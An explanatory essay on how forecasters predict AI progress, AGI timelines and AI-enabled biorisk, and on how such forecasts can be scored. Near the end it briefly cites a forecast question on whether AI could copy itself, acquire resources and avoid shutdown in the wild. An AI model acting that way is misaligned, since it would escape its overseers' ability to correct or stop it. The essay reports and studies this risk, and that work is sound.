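In its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question for the first time. The question is how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. On its scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives FRI's average levels for people who answered both times.

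| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Comparing the same people matters because panelists drop out. The 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves are about two thirds of those who took part in the first three waves. If skeptics had been more likely to leave, the panel's average would have risen even if no one had changed their mind.

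The averages don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer. The level superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest rose from 7 to 8. Experts already chose level 8 most often, and the share who chose it rose from 38% to 53%.

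The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, but ended almost exactly where the experts had started nine months earlier. They may have responded well to new evidence, or they may have been late to recognize what the experts already knew. FRI can't find out which by scoring the forecasts, because it decided in advance never to resolve this question.

A better test would look at several revisions in a row. Raising a forecast is the right response to surprising news, but good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance and thinks the coming year's news will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 30%. If the chance of a rise is *x*, the possible new forecasts must average out to the current one:

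0.40 = 0.60*x* + 0.30(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 1/3. Someone who thought a rise was more likely than that should already have given a higher forecast. If LEAP's panelists keep raising the same forecasts wave after wave, they are reacting too slowly. So far FRI has published only one revision of one question, which is not enough to tell whether this is happening.

A new question in the eighth wave provides some evidence of slowness. FRI asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, while the public's median was 2037. Superforecasters expected more progress than experts on this question, although they had generally expected slightly less in the first wave.

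The experts' answers fit together poorly. They expected the time horizon to more than double in eight months, from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December. But they did not expect it to reach eight hours, slightly more than another doubling, until 2030. In the first wave, one panelist noted that METR's results implied a four- to tenfold increase each year, and Murphy and colleagues considered this about right. Even at fourfold a year, the horizon would grow from 3.4 hours in December 2026 to eight hours by about August 2027.

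Some panelists may have expected progress to stall, or METR to stop measuring it, and either expectation would make the median date later. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is closer to the trend but still somewhat late. By spring 2026 they had updated more than the experts, but probably not enough.

### Todd's comparison with company leaders

In October 2026 Todd reviewed how accurate various groups' forecasts had been over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

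Todd also scored his own forecasts. Three of his five formal LEAP forecasts were within the ranges he had given, though not all of those questions have closed, and the other two were far too low. He also reviewed the less formal predictions in an article he published in March 2025, which many readers had said repeated company hype. He counts about three of those predictions as on track and three or four as too slow.

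Todd chose the questions and is one of the people being scored, so the test is not neutral. He also seems to have one date wrong. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most panelists. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert already expected 31% by the end of 2025. Todd's forecast was probably for 2025 as well. If so, he was about 9 points too low on a forecast made a few months ahead, a much smaller error than he reports.

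LEAP's figures give little support for ranking experts above superforecasters. The two groups' medians were similar on FrontierMath and AI-assisted work, and almost identical on the Millennium problems for 2030. The superforecasters' median was slightly higher on the time horizon. The XPT's benchmark questions are better evidence that experts had an advantage. The public's forecasts on FrontierMath were clearly lower than both groups'.

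The claim about company leaders is the hardest to check, because they did not answer LEAP's questions. Murphy and colleagues compared them with the panel partly by using the three-scenario question. The Forecasting Research Institute later had to reword that question's results, as its *Introducing LEAP* records. The leaders' public statements have no resolution criteria, and the leaders disagree with one another. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That August, Hassabis expected AI with all of people's cognitive abilities in five to ten years.

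Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders predict something will take six months, it will take six to 18. Nobody has shown that this holds for longer forecasts. If it did, something Amodei expected within three years could take up to nine years.

People who work at these companies have answered LEAP's questions, however. The 76 industry experts include 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry experts and the other experts, and few were statistically significant. With so few people from the leading companies, LEAP could easily miss a real difference between them and everyone else. But industry experts as a group have so far shown no sign of sharing their leaders' expectations in their numerical forecasts.

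## Forecasting when AGI will arrive

Most of the forecasts scored so far came due within a few years, but a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive may stay open for decades. AGI usually means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, but each survey defines it differently.

Tournaments identified good forecasters by scoring them on a hundred or more separate events. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so each person who gives a date will get a single score, much of which will be due to luck. Until then, forecasters get no feedback that would help them improve.

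People also disagree about what would count as AGI. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* made nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it was the only one without a definition. The report grades its own predictions every year, and judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. To grade this one in 2027, its writers will have to decide what AGI is as well as whether it has arrived.

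### The forecasts and their definitions

The XPT's organizers asked about AGI in two ways in 2022. One question was when there would be "advanced AI", which they defined as a single system that could pass a list of tests. The system had to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

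The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Naming a judge removes the need for a definition, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's standards as well as the technology. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so for that deadline the question only makes sense as a hypothetical about what he would say.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) shows that the 9% figure is the median of only five people. The median among all the experts who answered (between 12 and 15 people) was 3%.

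In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the standard as beating "top human performance" on most such tasks, which would be harder.

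Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. According to The Decoder, the weaker version requires a single system to do things a typical college graduate can do, including the math section of the SAT, and to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system that could prove a famous theorem but not explore every room would therefore not count. The criteria for general AI also include a robotics test.

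Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers. They asked when machines will outperform people at every task, which they call high-level machine intelligence, and separately when machines will be able to do every occupation, which they call full automation of labor.

The AI Futures Project uses a model to forecast when AI will reach two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's latest dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

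| Forecasters and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | Advanced AI | Median 2060 (90% interval 2035–2120) |
| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | Advanced AI | Median 2046 (90% interval 2029–2100) |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
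| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by panel majority | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065) |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, by panel majority | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 (quartiles September 2026 and November 2029) |
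| Metaculus, mid-2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 (quartiles March 2028 and October 2036) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

The other forecasters in the table mostly gave their dates directly. The AI Futures Project's researchers choose inputs for a model and then adjust its output where they think the model is missing something.

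An earlier milestone in the model is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to forecast when this milestone will arrive. The method starts from "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals.

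Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

An error in the starting point matters little. If engineers worked only 1.5 times as fast with AI, the date would be one doubling, or five months, later. The doubling time matters more. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo's longer figure was a judgment, based partly on the views of two researchers he respects who thought growth was slower.

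The project also extrapolated revenue and METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but the agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all depend on the same progress in AI.

AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous one had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

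The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

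They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Discarding the futures that don't match the evidence is a sound way to update if the model is right. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, and then there is no particular reason to trust the few simulations that remain. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

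The evidence behind METR's estimate is also mostly secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data. METR had measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests are misleading, because OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied. METR and Naam could both be right if AI progress is speeding up on well-specified problems while messy ones hold back the rest of the work.

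Even people who expect AGI soon disagree about whether it will arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. The post also criticizes people for changing their forecast dates so much in response to one report, when the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions and wording

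The two dates from the researcher survey are 69 years apart, and much of the gap seems to come from whether the question mentions tasks or occupations. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring businesses to deploy the machines, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Sarma and colleagues add that even when the definition stays the same, changes in framing can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

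The XPT's organizers found similar inconsistencies when they surveyed participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as deeply as such AI would. Superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Their earlier forecasts of when Bostrom would recognize AGI imply a chance of roughly 42% by then, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100. Part of this difference could be reasonable, because Bostrom might recognize AGI before it could replace all human labor.

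Another pair of answers in the same survey is inconsistent. The AI experts gave a 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. When asked simply whether output would grow that fast in any year by 2100, the same number of AI experts gave 5%. The second probability should have been at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. It may have been lower because the name "transformative AI" made rapid growth easier to imagine.

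Some comparisons show that forecasters disagree about more than wording. By Hadshar's account, the XPT's criteria for advanced AI were harder to meet than Metaculus's for weakly general AI, but easier than those for general AI. When the tournament closed, Metaculus's median dates were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. If the superforecasters had agreed with the Metaculus crowd, their date would have fallen between these, but it was 2060. At least 20 years of the difference between the two groups therefore came from different expectations about AI.

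The same is true of LEAP and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best human experts, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project expects its harder milestone about two decades sooner. LEAP also limits cost and requires a majority vote, which could delay its date somewhat, but hardly by that much.

Skilled forecasters also disagree sharply with each other. In January 2023, the Samotsvety group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, defined as a system that could pass for one of the most capable 5% of people with access to experts. A few months earlier, XPT superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would judge that AGI exists by 2030. The Bostrom question may be stricter, but it would have to be much stricter to explain such a large gap.

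When a forecast is made can matter as much as how it is worded. The researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence fell by 13 years between surveys taken one year apart. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was October 2042 at one point in 2022, but it had moved to 2028 by October of that year and to January 2026 by mid-2023. January 2026 passed without anyone meeting the criteria.

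Medians have also moved later. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced* (2020) was April 2030 by early 2025 and, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, April 2033 in February 2026. A few months later it had moved earlier again, to November 2030. LEAP's panelists answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR published its report on Anthropic, so their dates may have changed since.

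### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The tests of superforecasters' foresight covered little more than a year. A forecast made in 2026 for 2050 covers a period about 20 times as long.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT to test whether accurate forecasters see the distant future differently from inaccurate ones. It compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently expect more or less danger than the least accurate quarter.

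Short-run scores so far give no reason to favor either side of the argument about risk. They also don't show that accurate short-run forecasters are bad at long-range forecasts, because nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right.

The result is even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. An estimate of the risk from AI depends on how likely powerful AI is and on how dangerous it would be. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1% chance of causing human extinction if it does, puts the risk at 0.9%. So does someone who puts those chances at 30% and 3%. If accurate forecasters expected AGI sooner than others did but thought it safer, their risk estimates could still match everyone else's.

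The XPT could also have failed to detect a real link between measured accuracy and risk estimates. The resolved questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and participants' scores were close together, so the ranking partly reflects luck. Random error in a ranking pulls any correlation toward zero. Even if all 169 participants had complete scores, the margin of error on a correlation of zero would be about ±0.15. The data can rule out a strong link but not a weak one. A better test for timelines would compare people's scores on AI questions alone with their predicted dates for AGI under a single definition.

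More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, so a yes would favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. A no would be much weaker evidence, because it would favor the superforecasters' forecast by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Researchers rarely study long-range forecasts because they don't want to wait decades for the results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls a study of 25-year forecasts the only bright spot. Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and two colleagues published it in 2023 as *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

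Researchers scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer forecast periods on subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. This suggests that knowledge that helps with short-range forecasts can remain somewhat useful for long-range ones.

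The advantage depended on how a few large events turned out, however. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they recalculated them as if a nuclear war had occurred.

AGI is harder to forecast. The study covered many countries and borders, most of which did not change, whereas AGI is a single event in a fast-changing field. If AI experts are like the study's specialists, their lead over superforecasters on the XPT's benchmarks might carry over somewhat to dates for AGI, but geopolitics is only loosely comparable to AI.

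### Substitutes for feedback

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose ways to reward good work on questions whose answers are decades away. The XPT used some of these methods.

With reciprocal scoring, the organizer randomly divides strong forecasters into two teams and scores each team on how closely it predicts the other's median. Forecasters can therefore receive a score within days, even on a question about events 25 years away. Karger and colleagues suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, a practice they call shadowing.

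A team has reason to work carefully only if it expects the other team to do the same. Two teams can also score well by both guessing an obvious round number, so the rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

The method can't detect an error that both teams share. Suppose the true date is *T*, both teams are wrong by *b* in the same direction, and each also has an error of its own, *e*₁ or *e*₂. Their medians are

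*T* + *b* + *e*₁ and *T* + *b* + *e*₂.

The difference between the two teams' forecasts is *e*₁ − *e*₂. Reducing their own errors improves both teams' scores, but their shared error, *b*, has no effect on the scores. If both teams forecast 2050 and AGI arrives in 2032, both will still have received perfect scores.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. For example, someone at an AI company might have seen results that make AGI likely in 2030, but expect the other team, which hasn't seen them, to answer 2050. That person would get the best expected score by also answering 2050.

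The XPT used reciprocal scoring on long-run questions, so this problem may have affected the 2022 dates. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38% on the advanced AI question and 42% on the Bostrom question. They may have learned from one another, or moved toward the answer they expected others to give. The scoring did not force everyone to agree, because the spread of the AI experts' answers grew under the same rules, by 35% on advanced AI and 207% on Bostrom, though only nine and five experts answered, respectively.

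Karger and colleagues say measures like this deserve trust only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict things researchers can check. Their 2021 experiment provides some evidence of this, but only for questions with known answers.

**Early indicators.** The organizer can instead choose short-term questions whose answers should help predict the distant outcome. In an example from Karger and colleagues, the outcome is AI severely disrupting office work by 2040, and experts nominated three early signs in 2015. They wanted signs that were closely related to the outcome but not to each other, because three signs that always appear together provide little more information than one.

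Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040. The indicator is whether AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own by the end of 2028, and the forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance if AGI is coming by 2040 and a 30% chance if it isn't. If AI succeeds, the chance of AGI becomes

(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%.

If AI fails, the same calculation with 40% and 70% gives 12.5%. The forecaster's date would move, and others could check whether it moved by the right amount.

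But the 60% and 30% are themselves guesses, because nobody has seen how often such projects precede AGI. A forecaster can also change them afterward. Someone who decides in 2029 that multiweek projects were equally likely either way can stay at 20% whatever happens. Organizers should therefore record both probabilities before the indicator resolves. It is also hard to find indicators that would change people's forecasts much, and people can disagree about whether an indicator was measured properly, as the dispute between METR and Naam shows.

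XPT participants could win prizes for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizer can measure this on a question that resolves soon by comparing forecasts from before and after people read an explanation. If the question won't resolve for decades, the organizer can only see whether readers changed their minds, and a persuasive writer can move them in the wrong direction. Karger and colleagues suggest having teams predict how other teams will rate an explanation. This gives a quick score, but it brings back the problem of errors that the teams share.

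Forecasters' explanations are still worth collecting because some of their reasons can be checked long before the forecast date. XPT teams that expected AGI sooner argued that models might continue to improve predictably with more computing power and data. Teams that expected it later argued that this improvement might stop and that AGI would then need new breakthroughs. We will be able to see within years whether the improvement continues. Benchmarks can't test another argument for a late date, that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

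### Reading a published median date

LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the typical expert gives an 80% chance. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out that condition. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, which may not reflect the same person's answers.

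For most decisions, the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is more useful than the median forecast. A government planning for the next 13 years should pay more attention to that chance than to whether the median is 2047 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to pick a single date to plan around.

A forecast's conditions can matter as much as its numbers. The AI Futures Project's dates describe how soon AGI could arrive if companies went as fast as they could. If governments or companies slow development, the dates can pass without the forecast being wrong. A forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for the chance of a slowdown, which makes its dates later.

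Another year without AGI may do little to show which forecast is better. Take 50% as the AI Futures Project's chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, and suppose that a typical LEAP expert would have given 2%. If development continues at full speed and such AI has not arrived by then, the result will favor the LEAP expert's forecast by 0.98 to 0.50, or about 2 to 1. If it does arrive, the result will favor the AI Futures Project's forecast by 25 to 1.

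## Forecasting what would follow if AI reached a given capability

A government deciding whether to make DNA suppliers screen their customers needs to know both when AI will match expert virologists and how much more likely an epidemic would then become. Forecasters can estimate the second by answering a conditional question of the form "If AI can do X by date Y, how likely is Z?"

Officials can use the answers to plan a response before the capability exists. Researchers can use them to find out why people disagree. Two forecasters with different estimates of Z may expect different technology, or they may expect the same technology and disagree about its effects.

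Organizers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If ten questions each have a condition with a 10% chance of coming true, organizers can expect to score one. If the outcome being forecast is also rare, they will learn very little from that score.

### Conditional probabilities and causal effects

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years. Congress has an 80% chance of passing a safety law if there is an accident, and a 10% chance if there isn't. Without the law, the chance of a later catastrophe is 10% after an accident and 1% otherwise. The law halves the risk in both cases.

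The chance that the law passes is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%. If it passes, there is a two-thirds chance that an accident came first (0.16/0.24), so the chance of a catastrophe is

2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 0.5% = 3.5%.

If the law doesn't pass, the same calculation gives about 1.5%. A careful forecaster should therefore estimate a higher risk if the law passes, even though the law makes everyone safer, because its passage is evidence that something went wrong.

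Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found this ambiguity in their own questions, which asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe if various events happened, such as new regulation. Judging by the written explanations, most participants considered everything the event would reveal about the world, not just its direct effect. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether participants thought the events themselves would help or do harm.

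Someone watching for warning signs needs this kind of forecast, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know the risk if the law passes for reasons unrelated to any accident. Question writers can ask for that risk directly, but the answer is hard to score unless the law passes or fails almost at random.

### AI and the risk of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026.

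In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
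| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards were a package in which AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and prevent users from getting around the models' restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Experts thought the package would remove about 90% of the added risk, but these figures don't show how much each part would contribute.

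### When the capability arrives years early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. When the researchers tested human teams for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top team.

A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will reach a capability and still be right about what would follow. The typical expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026. If AI did pass by then, an expert who stands by the 1.5% should raise the overall estimate to match. The original estimates also imply that the typical expert gave AI at most a 20% chance (0.3/1.5) of passing in time, since the risk if it didn't pass can't be below zero.

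But the 1.5% may also have been wrong. People who expect a capability in the 2030s but have to imagine it in 2026 may picture a much broader advance in AI. They might assume, for example, that an AI this good at answering virology questions could also guide a beginner through the laboratory work. If the AI that passes the test is less capable than that, their conditional forecast no longer applies.

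Later evidence gives this some support. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the virology test. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold increase, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, however, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone failed to update their forecast.

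The same forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks used in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group did.

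In the first study, superforecasters and biology experts underestimated AI's score on a written test. Epoch AI had cited this study as evidence that they drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology, but forecasters overestimated AI's practical help in the trial. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for superforecasters, though the samples were small.

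The trial doesn't show that AI is useless to novices. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025.

Parry and colleagues had also asked how forecasters would respond to other results. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the people with AI succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. After seeing the real results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

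The first study's comparison of safeguards is probably its most durable result, because it assumes that AI can already help half of non-experts make influenza virus and so doesn't depend on when that happens. If AI reaches dangerous capabilities sooner than expected, governments have less time to put the safeguards in place.

Researchers can also calculate the risk from separate assumptions instead of asking forecasters for it directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts AI test results into estimated deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and compares the author's estimate with those of six experts and five superforecasters. If researchers later learn that a test means less than they thought, they can change one assumption and recalculate without surveying everyone again.

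### What faster AI research would bring

In 2025, METR and FRI asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI could do AI research. The main question was whether progress would become at least three times as fast.

They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods have also halved the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The answer would be yes if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

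The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only half a percentage point, to 20.5%.

METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Most of the gap between the two groups' medians does close, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts' forecasts may have changed little because they already expected AI to succeed, or because they thought something else, such as a shortage of chips, would limit the pace of progress. Both groups would have learned little from a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

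The groups were much further apart on what acceleration would do to society. Both estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the superforecasters' estimates remained far below the experts'.

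The forecasts differed partly because participants imagined different things. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. Superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent extreme effects. Because there were so few participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, recruiting one or two different people could have changed the medians considerably.

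The acceleration question is still open. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, but that is below the threshold and uses a different measure. The two-year period has to end before 2029, so progress would need to average three times the old pace from about the start of 2027 at the latest.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

After the XPT failed to bring AI risk skeptics and people concerned about the risk closer to agreement, FRI's follow-up project asked 11 participants from each side to look for evidence that would. They looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) from AI by 2100.

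Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and suggested questions. The project collected about 250 question ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

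A good question has a reasonable chance of either answer, and the answer would change the forecast. The forecaster in the last section's example would raise their probability of AGI from 20% to 33% if AI completed multiweek software projects, and lower it to 12.5% if it didn't. Those figures imply a 36% chance that AI will complete them, so the average change is 0.36 × 13.3 + 0.64 × 7.5, or about 10 percentage points.

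Rosenberg and colleagues measured changes on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 0.1% to 0.2% is a bigger change than going from 15% to 18%. They compared each question with an imaginary oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The typical participant's own best question provided 5 to 10% as much information as the oracle. For a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, this is like a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes, where a yes would lower the estimate to 6% and a no would raise it to 30%.

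For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. Concerned participants would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. Skeptics would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would suggest that important new information had appeared, though the forecasts don't show what that information would be.

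The question most likely to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The skeptics' median forecast was 1%, and the concerned group's was 25%.

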